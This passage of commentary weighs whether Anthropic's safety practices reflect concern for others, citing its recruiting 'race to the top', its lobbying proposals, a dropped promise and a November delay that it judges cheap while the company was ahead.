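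Amodei says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls the result a "race to the top". Reputation can spread safety measures where altruism alone might not, because a rival can copy a measure merely to attract staff. But it favours measures that recruits and customers can see. Mowshowitz says that the companies have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Few recruits are likely to choose an employer because it grants that access.

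Concern for others is probably one of several motives at Anthropic. Its founders have pledged most of their wealth, and its latest proposals would expose it to stricter state laws and keep it liable for damages, which a purely commercial lobbyist would be unlikely to propose. The dropped promise and the October bill suggest that the company puts this concern second when it feels threatened by a rival or by the government.

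The November delay is hard to interpret as evidence of concern for others because Anthropic was at the forefront when it announced the delay. A company with a lead can wait six weeks without much harm to its position, and the February policy had kept open the possibility of pausing while ahead. Smaller research projects also continue during the delay. UA.News cites a warning in Yahoo Finance that an extension beyond January could affect the business in the second half of 2027. If safety work is unfinished in January and a competitor has caught up, a further delay would hurt Anthropic much more. Choosing to delay anyway would be better evidence of concern than anything the company did in 2026.
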